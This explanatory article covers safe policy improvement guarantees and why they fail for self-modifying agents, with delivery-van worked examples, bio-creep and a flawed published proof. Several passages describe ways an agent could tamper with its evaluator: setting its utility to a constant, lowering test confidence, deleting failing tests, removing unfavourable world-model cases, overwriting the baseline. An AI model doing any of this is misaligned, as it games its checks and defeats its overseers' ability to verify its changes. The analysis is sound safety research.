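# Why do-no-worse guarantees for policies do not carry over to an agent that modifies its own evaluator

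## Policies, evaluators and what an agent can change in itself

Safe policy improvement is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The methods address the risk that a new policy, or way of acting, looks better than the current one on a few weeks of data but turns out worse in use. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the designer keeps the current policy unless there is a certificate that the new one beats it with high probability.

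A do-no-worse guarantee compares two policies using the same evaluator. Some agents can now rewrite parts of themselves, possibly including that evaluator. Whether the guarantee still holds after such a change depends on what was measured and which evaluator was used.

### Policies and returns

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. It may give one action for each state of the environment or probabilities over several, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines both kinds. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule (how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action) and a reward rule that attaches a number to each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got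 there. For a delivery van, "at the depot, twelve parcels aboard, battery half full" is a state and "take the ring road" is an action. The agent typically does not know the transition rule, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, and has to learn from experience which policies do well.

A policy's performance is its return, the expected total reward it earns. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the usual formula, which averages the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over all possible chance outcomes. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 now and another of 1 at the next step add up to 1.9.

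The baseline policy is the one now in use, which serves as the standard of comparison and as the fallback if the candidate fails. As *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the problem, the agent usually has a log of past actions and their results to work from, and the new policy must do better in the true environment, not just in a model fitted to the log. "Better" can mean a higher return from the starting state. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) also defines a stricter sense, in which the new policy must do at least as well from every state. A delivery policy that speeds up deliveries in the city centre by neglecting one suburb could be better in the first sense without meeting the stricter one.

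A do-no-worse guarantee is a proof that, with a stated probability, an accepted policy has a return no lower than the baseline's, up to a stated tolerance. (*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calls the tolerance the admissible performance loss, ζ, and sets the probability with a confidence parameter, δ.)

### The three parts of an evaluator

A policy's return always depends on an evaluator, which is everything that determines whether a change counts as an improvement. The evaluator has three parts: a utility function that determines which outcomes are good, a world model that predicts what an untried policy would lead to, and a verifier that determines when the evidence is good enough. An agent may be able to change any of them.

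The utility function assigns a value to each outcome, as the reward does in reinforcement learning. An agent might change its utility function by editing the weights in a configuration file, or by retraining the model that computes its rewards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that enters its moves as text. A bug in the interface also lets it enter a command that sets its utility function to the constant 1. If it does, every position, even a lost one, has the highest possible value.

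An evaluator has to score an untried policy by predicting its results, and it does this with a world model, the part of the evaluator that predicts what will happen. Everitt and colleagues call this model the agent's belief, and define it as a probability for each next observation given everything the agent has seen and done so far. For a delivery agent, it might be a simulator that estimates how many parcels break at a given speed. The agent could retrain the simulator on other data or replace it with a coarser one that runs faster. Either change can change a policy's score even though the policy and the agent's aims stay the same. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) combines safe policy improvement with a world model that the agent learns as it goes, and relates the model's errors in predicting transitions and rewards to the quality of the internal representation that the policy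 uses.

The verifier accepts or rejects a proposed change. It can be a statistical test, a suite of software tests or a program that checks proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "gate" and gives as examples a reward model, a regression test suite (tests that catch what a change has broken) and an automated reviewer. The gate must stop and return a yes or a no. The paper keeps it strictly separate from the true score it stands in for. This distinction matters because a new verifier changes which policies are accepted but not how good they are. An agent could lower the confidence its test requires from 95% to 60%, delete a test that keeps failing, or install a more lenient reviewer.

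People who build self-modifying agents already guard against this last kind of change. The coding agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) edits its own code under a written task prompt that forbids it to change the tests or the evaluation infrastructure. A written prohibition works only if the agent obeys it. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a gate offers no stable protection if it lies entirely within code the agent may edit. They argue that the gate needs outside enforcement, protection in the hardware or the runtime, or a rule that restricts changes to the gate as strictly as the gate restricts other changes.

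One component often fills two roles. A reward model, for example, can supply the utility function and also act as the verifier. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) divides a system slightly differently, into rules, mechanisms that modify the rules, and criteria that judge the modifications. In ordinary training, the network's weights are rules, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) is a mechanism, and the loss function (the measure of error that the optimizer tries to reduce) is a criterion. Koch allows that a single component may fill several of these roles, but insists on analysing the roles separately. The utility function, the world model and the verifier should also be analysed separately, because an edit to one file may change two of them at once.

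A proof that an accepted policy is no worse than the baseline assumes that the same evaluator measures both policies. That assumption may not hold when an agent changes its own evaluator. Koch holds that any definite guarantee about self-modification is relative to a context that stays stable while the judgement is made. If that is right, we have to ask whether each guarantee is relative to the evaluator before the change or the one after. Everitt and colleagues use the one before, measuring an agent's performance by its initial utility function, whatever it adopts later. They acknowledge that this assumes the initial function captures what the designers want. This choice is natural, but if the designers got the initial function wrong, a change to it may be exactly what they would want.

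### A delivery agent with three policies

A small invented case makes the question concrete. A company runs a delivery agent that can follow any of three policies. P0, the baseline, drives cautiously. P1 drives a little faster, and P2 rushes. For each policy, d is the share of parcels that it delivers on time and b is the share that it damages. (A parcel can arrive on time and broken, which is how the two shares for P2 can add up to more than 1.)

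Evaluator E1 gives one point for each parcel delivered on time and subtracts two for each damaged parcel, so a policy's return per parcel is d − 2b. Evaluator E2 counts only deliveries, so the return per parcel is d.

| Policy | Delivery rate d | Damage rate b | Score under E1 (d − 2b) | Score under E2 (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 (baseline) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| P1 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
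| P2 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

E1 and E2 differ only in their utility functions. The table gives the true rates, which a real agent would have to estimate from its logs and world model. P1 scores above P0 in both of the last two columns, while P2 scores lowest in one and highest in the other.

### Learning and self-modification

Nearly every learning system changes its behaviour, so that alone does not break a guarantee designed for such systems. Whether the guarantee holds depends on what exactly changes.

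Suppose the delivery agent follows a fixed learning rule: each morning, use the driving speed with the best average score so far, but every tenth day try a different one. The agent drives slowly in January and faster by March, so its mapping from states to actions has changed, even though the rule is the same. Anyone with the rule and the log of past days could work out how the agent will choose tomorrow's speed. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of the whole history, which is everything the agent has done and observed so far. Under this definition, SARSA and Q-learning, two standard algorithms that keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, follow one policy from start to finish, so their learning is not self-modification.

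An agent modifies itself when something it does replaces that function. In the formal models of Everitt and colleagues, each action affects the world and also chooses the next policy or the next utility function. Their standard example is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own source code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. An agent can also modify itself unintentionally, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its future policy.

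A switch from P0 to P1 may or may not be a self-modification. If a fixed program makes the switch whenever a test succeeds, that program is the policy over histories, and the switch leaves it unchanged. If the agent instead overwrites that program, it has modified itself.

This distinction is less sharp than it sounds. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, list five things a self-improving agent can change: its update rules, the family of functions it can represent, its architecture, the computing substrate with its memory, and the filter that approves edits. They also point out that a learner that switches between update rules can still amount to a single history-dependent procedure. A system can always be described as one fixed rule if its boundary is drawn widely enough. Koch makes a similar point about who does the modifying. A network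 trained by an outside optimizer does not change itself, but if the optimizer is counted as part of the system, the same training run may qualify as self-modification.

So the label depends partly on where one draws the agent's boundary. For a do-no-worse guarantee, it is more useful to ask whether the same evaluator scores the old and new policies, which one can answer wherever the boundary lies. In ordinary learning, the same evaluator scores both almost by definition. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, under which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, according to a performance measure P, improves with experience. P is given at the outset, and learning does not change it.

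Rather deep changes can pass too. Pu and colleagues describe three variants of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The first variant rewrites its own instructions so that it runs the tests before submitting. The second revises the rule that selects which past attempts to train on, which affects how it learns later policies. The third revises the procedure that revises such rules, replacing a direct adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. That is a change to how the agent changes how it learns, and yet the task objective and the acceptance criteria stay fixed in all three. (Their general definition leaves room for more, since they count the objective and the criteria for judging learned models among the things that a system might revise.)

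The same pattern appears in a working system. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) edits the weights of its own neural network. It found that its replies run past the length limit far more often when they open by restating what "the user" wants than when they open by naming the goal, and it curbed the habit with a small edit to one layer. A nightly confirmation run then tests its changes on 256 tasks reserved for the purpose and withheld from the agent. One night, the agent completed more tasks in its own small tests, but the confirmation run, which it could not alter, showed no gain. If the network had judged its edits only by its own tests, it would have counted an improvement.

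Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that the best-known self-improving coding agents, including the Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines, keep their evaluation criterion outside the loop in this way. Their own system instead develops new evaluators alongside the agents and can replace the evaluator at set checkpoints. A few months earlier, Koch had found no uncontroversial case of an artificial system revising its own criterion. The Red Queen Gödel Machine may not be an uncontroversial case either, because a new evaluator can replace the current one only by outscoring it against a standard that includes a fixed set of reference labels.

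## What a do-no-worse guarantee for a policy proves

Methods of safe policy improvement use the logged data in different ways, but they aim at much the same inequality. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, write it like this:

P( ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here π is the new policy, π_b is the baseline, and M* is the true environment, including its transition rule P*, reward function R* and discount γ. ρ(π, M*) is the return of π in M* from the starting state. The tolerance ζ (zeta) is in the same units as the return, and δ (delta) is the chance of error that the user accepts. Suppose the delivery company sets δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.02. P0 earns 0.50 per parcel under E1, so there is at most a 5% chance that the method produces a policy earning less than 0.48.

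Both sides of the inequality use the same M* with the same reward function, and the guarantee holds even if that reward function is bad.

The 5% applies to the procedure. If the company repeated it many times, each time with a fresh log gathered in the same way, at most 5% of the repetitions would end with a policy below the line. Any particular policy is either below the line or not, so Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, treat "this policy is safe" as a statement about our beliefs given the data, not about the policy itself. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start instead from a probability over possible environments given the one log at hand, so they call their bounds Bayesian.

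### Testing one candidate on held-back data

The method of Thomas and colleagues is close to an ordinary hypothesis test. It puts a fifth of the logged runs into a training set and the rest into a test set. It uses the training set to find one promising candidate policy, then uses the test set to decide whether that candidate passes.

The split matters because a search that tests many policies on the same data will eventually find one that passes by luck. If two candidates each have probability δ of wrongly passing, the chance of a mistake can reach 2δ, and a real search tests far more than two.

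The test has to use a log that the baseline produced, because the candidate has never run. The algorithm therefore reweights the logged runs, a method called importance sampling. It multiplies the return of each run by the product over all steps of π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), where π(a|s) and π_b(a|s) are the probabilities that the candidate and the baseline, respectively, take the logged action a in state s. Runs that are more likely under the candidate than under the baseline get more weight. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return, as long as the baseline sometimes takes every action that the candidate takes. If it doesn't, the estimate is too low on average, which is the safer direction for an error.

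The algorithm subtracts a margin from that average, and the size of the margin depends on the amount of data and on δ. If the resulting lower bound is at least the user's floor ρ₋, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in use.

Suppose the van in the delivery example can drive each parcel at a steady or brisk speed, and that P0 picks brisk at random for a quarter of the parcels and P1 for three quarters. Under E1, parcels average 0.46 at the steady speed and 0.62 at the brisk speed. This gives the same returns as before, 0.50 for P0 and 0.58 for P1.

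Suppose a log covers 1,000 parcels driven by P0, 750 steadily and 250 briskly. Each steady parcel has a weight of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, and each brisk one has a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. The weighted average is (750 × 1/3 × 0.46 + 250 × 3 × 0.62)/1,000 = 0.58, which is P1's return, although P1 drove none of these parcels.

We can calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound than the one in the paper. For n test parcels, the margin is (range of the scores) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). A parcel's score under E1 lies between −2 and 1, and a weight of up to 3 widens this to between −6 and 3, a range of 9. Suppose δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.50, and the weighted average is 0.58. The test then goes as follows.

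| Test parcels n | Margin | Lower bound on P1's return | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.470 | Keep P0 |
| 20,000 | 0.078 | 0.502 | Accept P1 |
| 40,000 | 0.055 | 0.525 | Accept P1 |

P1 is the better policy in every row, so a rejection is not evidence that a candidate is worse. The break-even point is about 19,000 test parcels, or nearly 24,000 parcels in the whole log. If P1 had been used on the test parcels, the range would have been 3, and about 2,100 test parcels would have been enough. Reweighting therefore requires about nine times as many test parcels here.

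The problem gets much worse in longer tasks because the weights multiply. A run of ten steps with a ratio of 3 at each step has a weight of 59,049. Laroche and colleagues cite a result showing that the amount of data this kind of method needs grows exponentially with the length of the task.

Strictly, the guarantee is that the return is at least ρ₋. This is a do-no-worse guarantee only if ρ₋ is the baseline's return. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set ρ₋ to an estimate of that return. If the estimate is 0.03 too low, a policy can meet the guarantee with a return up to 0.03 below the baseline's.

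The paper also gives two ways to compute the margin that need less data, a t-test and a bootstrap (which resamples the data to see how much the average varies). Both rely on assumptions that are usually false, though reasonable with plenty of data, so the paper calls the resulting algorithms "semi-safe". On simulated data with a 5% error allowance, the strict bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, while the bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5%. But the strict bound needs more data. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a batch of 900 runs was enough for the strict version to produce an improvement, while the bootstrap could certify improvements with as few as 50.

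### Comparing both policies in the same plausible environment

A second approach leaves the agent with a model and a statement of how wrong the model might be. In Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, an error function e(x, a) limits how far the estimated transition probabilities for action a in state x can be from the true ones. All the transition rules within those limits form a set Ξ of plausible environments. The method then looks for the policy that solves

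max over π of [ min over ξ in Ξ of ( ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ) ) ]

For each policy, the method finds the plausible environment ξ in which the policy's advantage over the baseline is smallest. It then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage.

The resulting policy is safe because the maximisation may choose the baseline itself, whose advantage over itself is 0 in every environment. The maximum worst-case advantage is therefore at least 0. If the true environment belongs to Ξ, the chosen policy's true advantage is at least as large as its worst-case advantage, so it is also at least 0, and the tolerance ζ is zero. The guarantee can fail only if Ξ misses the true environment, and δ limits the probability of that when e comes from a statistical bound.

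It is important that both policies face the same ξ. Suppose the company doesn't know whether the coming season will be dry or wet, and its model gives these returns under E1:

| Plausible environment | P0 | P1 | Advantage of P1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry roads | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Wet roads | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

P1's worst-case advantage is 0.05, so P1 is safe. A more common test compares the candidate's worst return with the baseline's best, and P1 fails it (0.47 against 0.55). As Petrik and colleagues point out, even the baseline can fail such a test against itself, and here it does (0.42 against 0.55). These results depend on the set. An agent that removed the wet row from its model would raise P1's certified advantage to 0.08 without changing how anyone drives.

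Sometimes only a mixture of policies gives a certified gain. In an example from the paper, one action beats the baseline by 1 in the first plausible environment and by 0 in the second, and another action does the reverse. Either action alone has a worst-case advantage of 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin gains 1/2 on average in both environments.

The drawback is that the problem is NP-hard, as Petrik and colleagues prove, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time. Even finding the worst environment for one given policy is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if one knows exactly what happens under the baseline, and Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm assumes this. Laroche and colleagues object that this assumption is very restrictive and that the formal proof doesn't cover the approximation. In their experiments, the baseline takes every action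 some of the time, so the assumption removes all uncertainty and the method becomes ordinary, unsafe learning from the log.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues propose a tractable alternative called baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. It starts from an estimated environment M̂, built from the transition frequencies and average rewards in the log. An agent that just looked for the best policy in M̂ would tend to favor actions that appear only two or three times in the log and happened to go well.

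SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. If a pair occurs fewer than N∧ times, a threshold the user chooses, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline does. The rest of the probability goes to whichever well-sampled action looks best in M̂. Suppose the baseline P0 drives briskly on a mountain road 10% of the time, the log holds 12 such trips, and N∧ is 1,000. Then the new policy also drives briskly there 10% of the time, however well or badly those 12 trips went.

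The proof has to turn a count of visits into a limit on lost return.

1. A concentration inequality (a limit on how far an average is likely to stray from the true value) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all well-sampled pairs lie within ε = √( (2/N∧) · log( 2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| / δ ) ) of the truth. Here |X| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For rewards, the error is ε times the largest possible reward.
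2. For any policy that copies the baseline on the rare pairs, the returns in M̂ and in M* then differ by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ), where V_max is an upper limit on the size of the return. The rare pairs need no estimates of their own. The proof folds each stretch in which the policy only imitates the baseline into a single longer step, and the log shows directly how such steps turn out. This works only if the baseline itself produced the log.
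3. The baseline trivially copies itself, so the limit in step 2 applies to it too. The comparison of the two policies can therefore be off by at most twice that amount, 4εV_max/(1 − γ).

The theorem's tolerance is this error minus the advantage that the new policy shows in M̂:

ζ = (4·V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log( 2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

The bracket is never negative, because the baseline is again an allowed choice and π is the best allowed policy in M̂. The first term shrinks as 1/√N∧, so halving it takes four times as many visits.

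In the delivery example there is one state and there are two speeds. Parcels don't affect one another, so γ = 0 and V_max = 2. With δ = 0.05, the first term is 8·√(10.15/N∧). Instead of P1, SPIBB would pick "always brisk", whose return of 0.62 is 0.12 above P0's. If the estimates are accurate, N∧ = 10,000 gives ζ = 0.255 − 0.12 = 0.135, which is larger than the hoped-for gain of 0.12. At N∧ = 40,000, ζ is 0.007. At N∧ = 160,000, it is −0.056, and a negative tolerance means that the improvement is certified. Since P0 drives only a quarter of its parcels briskly, reaching N∧ = 160,000 requires a log of 640,000 parcels.

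Reweighting needs far less data than SPIBB in a one-step task, but more data in a long one. If V_max stays the same, SPIBB's tolerance grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the usual measure of how far ahead the agent has to plan.

Laroche and colleagues credit the threshold N∧ for their advance over an earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues. That theorem gives a similar bound for the policy that is best in M̂, but the bound depends on the least-visited pair in the whole log. In the SPIBB experiments, some pairs were so rare that this bound would have been trivial. Copying the baseline on those pairs removes them from the calculation. A higher N∧ makes the guarantee stronger but allows fewer changes, and if N∧ is high enough, the new policy is just the baseline.

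### What the methods hold fixed

All three proofs take certain things as given. The table sets them out.

| Premise | High-confidence test | Robust baseline regret | Baseline bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Same in the log and in later use | Known exactly | Fixed, estimated from the log |
| Plausible environments | Any environment whose rules stay constant | A set that contains the true transition rule | Finite environments within the error limits |
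| Data-gathering process | Independent runs, with known action probabilities | Data or expert knowledge that justifies the error function | A log that the baseline produced |
| Confidence bound | Lower bound on the average weighted return | Error function e(x, a) | Error limit for pairs seen at least N∧ times |
| Acceptance rule | Lower bound of at least ρ₋, on data kept for the test | Largest worst-case advantage | Best policy in M̂ that copies the baseline on rare pairs |
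| Baseline as a fallback | Stays in use if the candidate fails | Is one of the policies to choose from | Fills in wherever data are thin |

Four of the six rows describe parts of the evaluator. The reward function is the utility function, the plausible environments belong to the world model, and the confidence bound and acceptance rule make up the verifier. The log and the fallback are outside the evaluator, but an agent that can write to its own files could damage them too, for instance by overwriting P0 with a candidate before the test has finished.

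The proofs apply only if their premises hold, which has to be checked separately. For example, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate if the rules of the environment drift, and they mention that firms often retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason.

It is sometimes possible to weaken a premise at a price. Simão and colleagues ask what happens if nobody has the baseline policy, as when doctors made the logged decisions, and the algorithm has to estimate it from their behaviour. Any method with a guarantee (ζ, δ) then has the weaker guarantee (ζ̂, δ̂), with

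δ̂ = δ + 2δ′ and ζ̂ = ζ + (2·R_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (3·|X|·|A| + 4·log(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

where R_max is the largest possible reward, N is the number of logged runs and δ′ is the extra chance of error that the user allows for the estimate. For the delivery company, with 10,000 parcels and δ′ = 0.01, not knowing P0 exactly would add 0.14 to the tolerance and raise the chance of error from 5% to 7%.

*LEASE* (2024) similarly weakens the assumption that the algorithm knows the reward function. It deals with systems that learn a reward model from preferences between behaviours, and adds a term for the reward model's errors to the bound on policy improvement. The bound still measures both the old and the new policy by a true reward function R*, which is unknown but fixed. In both cases, the algorithm is assumed to know less, but there is still one true baseline and one true reward that it can be wrong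 about.

### A published guarantee that failed

The confidence bound and the acceptance rule are only as good as the mathematical argument behind them, and in one case that argument had a hole. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* relaxes SPIBB's all-or-nothing treatment of rare pairs. In every state, the new policy has a budget ε for departing from the baseline. Moving probability to or from an action uses up the amount moved times the uncertainty e(x, a) of that action:

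sum over a of e(x, a) · |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε

The policy can thus make small changes even where data are thin. The paper presented the method, Soft-SPIBB, as provably safe.

One step of the proof assumes that, from any state-action pair, the average uncertainty of the next pair is at most κ times the present uncertainty, with κ less than 1/γ. The proof needs a bound like this because errors at later steps add to the error in the return. The discount multiplies these errors by γ at each step, but they can still grow if uncertainty increases faster than the discount shrinks it.

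Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found a very simple environment where the assumption fails. Its starting state has a single action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits. If the agent has visited the start 100 times and each of four end states 25 times, the uncertainty is proportional to 1/10 at the start and 1/5 at each end state, so it doubles in one step. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows it to grow by a factor of at most about 1.05.

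The factor is at least √n for any log that contains every state at least once. For any discount above about 0.71, two end states are enough to violate the assumption. Scholl and colleagues also searched the randomly generated environments that the original paper had used as a benchmark, and found no baseline and log that satisfied the assumption for all pairs at any discount above 0.6.

By then others had repeated the safety claim, including Simão and colleagues. Their theorem about estimated baselines still holds, since it covers any method that already has a guarantee. But Soft-SPIBB, one of the two methods they applied it to, turned out not to have a guarantee, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

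Scholl and colleagues based the repair on a different theorem in the original paper. That theorem avoids the assumption but requires the new policy to be "advantageous", meaning that in every state its actions must have at least as high an estimated value, on average, as the baseline's. Soft-SPIBB doesn't ensure this if it runs for more than one round of improvement, so they added the requirement as an explicit constraint.

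They also had to fix the estimate. The original proof applied Hoeffding's inequality, which needs a sum of independent quantities, to values calculated inside the model M̂, and they could see no way to justify that. Their version instead averages the returns that followed each state-action pair in the log. With probability at least 1 − δ, the repaired algorithm's policy then falls short of the baseline by at most εG_max/(1 − γ) in any state, where G_max is an upper limit on the size of a return. The averaged returns must be independent of each other, which rules out using returns from overlapping stretches of one long run.

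None of this showed up in benchmarks. Soft-SPIBB did slightly better in the tests than its repaired successor, and the best performer in the family was another variant that has no proof. Running the code more carefully wouldn't have helped either, since it did what the paper described. The mistake was in the argument connecting the budget to the return, and people found it by reading that argument. A reader also found a smaller mistake in the guarantee for the high-confidence method. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) credits Dohyun Kim with noticing that the stated limit on the chance of error over k successive updates should have been kδ, not 2δ.

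Logicians call a verifier sound if everything it accepts has the property it is meant to check. Nobody had proved that the Soft-SPIBB acceptance rule was sound, although for three years researchers wrote that it had been proved. An agent that used the rule to approve its own changes could not have noticed this unless it could also examine the proof and had some independent reason to trust its own examination.

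### How tight the bounds are

Even when the proofs are correct, the guarantees are often too weak to be of much practical use. Scholl and colleagues measured this on Wet Chicken, a small test problem with 25 states and 5 actions. A boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. A random policy scores 20.7, the baseline 29.5, and the best possible policy 43.1.

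The researchers set a loose tolerance of 8 at δ = 0.05, which certifies a score of 21.5, just above random. Even for this, SPIBB would need N∧ = 1,832,114 visits to a state-action pair before it could change the policy there. If visits were spread evenly over the 125 pairs, the log would have to contain about 229 million steps. When the researchers ignored the guarantee and tuned SPIBB for performance, the best threshold was 7 visits. For the soft variants they used δ = 1, at which the theorem guarantees nothing.

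So the same code performs well at one setting and has a meaningful guarantee at another, and the two settings differ by a factor of more than 200,000. It is easy to run the code at the first setting while citing the guarantee for the second.

The repaired soft method does better than SPIBB here. Given a log of a million steps and the same certified floor of 21.5, its worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper inequality that accounts for the variance of the returns. The floor held in all 10,000 runs, which suggests that the bounds are much looser than they need to be. A third method, DUIPI, gave a bound of 37.6 and a worst-1% average of 38.0 on the same amount of data, but it relies on assuming that the values are normally distributed and on ignoring correlations between the estimates.

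The more recent *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* uses known structure in the environment to try to get more from small logs. It notes that binary search can find the threshold N∧ for a chosen ζ and δ. Its version of the bound gives each estimate a share δ/(2|S|²|A|²) of the permitted error, where |S| is the number of states, instead of using the 2^|X| in the original theorem.

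*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* combines safe policy improvement with a shield, a filter that blocks every action not provably safe according to a model. It builds the shield from the log and a list of safe and unsafe states. Shielded improvement beat unshielded improvement on average and in the worst cases, and the gain was largest with little data. Both approaches need less data because they rely on extra knowledge about the environment, which someone has to supply and which adds another premise to the guarantee.

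## Chaining many certified changes under one fixed evaluator

A do-no-worse guarantee covers one change, but an agent that improves itself makes many, and each accepted policy becomes the baseline for the next test. Suppose every step has the tolerance ζ and the error probability δ. After K steps, the single guarantees combine into

ρ(π_K, M*) ≥ ρ(π_0, M*) − Kζ, with probability at least 1 − Kδ

We derive this by writing the total change in return as the sum of the K single changes. Each intermediate return appears in that sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The two terms cancel, but only if the same evaluator measured the return both times.

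### How errors and tolerances add up

With δ = 0.05, the probability 1 − Kδ reaches zero at 20 steps, after which the combined guarantee tells us nothing. The formula somewhat overstates the risk, but the real risk can still be high. If all 20 candidates are bad and each has an independent 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Tolerances add up even if no test makes a mistake. A tolerance of 0.01 per step permits a loss of 0.30 after 30 steps. The delivery agent, which starts with P0 at 0.50 under E1, could end at 0.20. After 15 steps it could be at 0.35, the score of P2, which damages a quarter of its parcels. A direct comparison with P0 would reject P2, but a series of accepted steps can reach the same score. More data wouldn't help, because each step's true loss is within the tolerance.

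### Bio-creep in medical software

This kind of drift can also happen in drug trials, where statisticians call it bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial checks that a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one, so if each trial compares against the latest approved drug, the approved drugs can get gradually worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined whether the same thing could happen to diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed letting manufacturers release updates without a new review if they followed a protocol the agency had approved in advance.

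In their simulations, the software sorts patients into ill and healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. A new version is acceptable if it is at most 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one. In one simulation, each new version is 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates with each update. Every version is acceptable compared with the one before it, but both measures fall by 0.0125 every two updates. The researchers ran this simulation for 200 time points and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

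| Approval rule | Versions approved, including the first | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 1.00 | 0.787 | 0.788 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 9.86 | 0.719 | 0.715 |
| Compare with the first version | 2.22 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Compare with all approved versions | 1.96 | 0.781 | 0.778 |

Comparing only with the last approved version cost about 0.07 on both measures, which is more than the margin for a single step.

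Comparing only with the first version worked here but failed in another simulation, where the versions improved at first and then alternately got worse and better. The first version was weak (0.697 on both measures), so a later version could lose most of the progress and still pass. With that rule, the final version scored 0.749 on both measures, compared with 0.799 when new versions were checked against all approved versions.

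The rule that compares with all approved versions also has to handle error probabilities that add up across tests. Feng and colleagues give it an error budget of 0.2 for a moving window of 15 time points. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. The guarantee therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals within any one window, but not over the product's whole life. With an unlimited window, the rule would never get any of its budget back and would gradually lose its ability to approve anything. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", after the usual symbol for a test's error probability. Feng and colleagues conclude that their automatic rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic protocol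 in between.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, since revised) replaces the formal proof that the original Gödel machine requires with a statistical test, and addresses both kinds of accumulation.

Let s_k be the current system at the k-th test and c_k the candidate. The utility U(s) is the average score of system s, between 0 and 1, over a fixed distribution of tasks. The true gain is μ_k = U(c_k) − U(s_k). The null hypothesis, which the evidence has to overturn before the candidate can replace the current system, is

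H_k: μ_k ≤ 0

Accepting a change that makes no difference counts as a mistake. The test's tolerance is zero, so there are no tolerated losses to accumulate. Wu and colleagues note that a test with a positive tolerance could repeatedly approve small losses, as in bio-creep.

To limit the accumulation of errors, the permitted error probability shrinks from test to test:

α_k = δ/[k(k+1)]

With δ = 0.05, the first test gets an allowance of 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the twentieth 0.00012. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first K allowances add up to δ(1 − 1/(K+1)), which is always less than δ.

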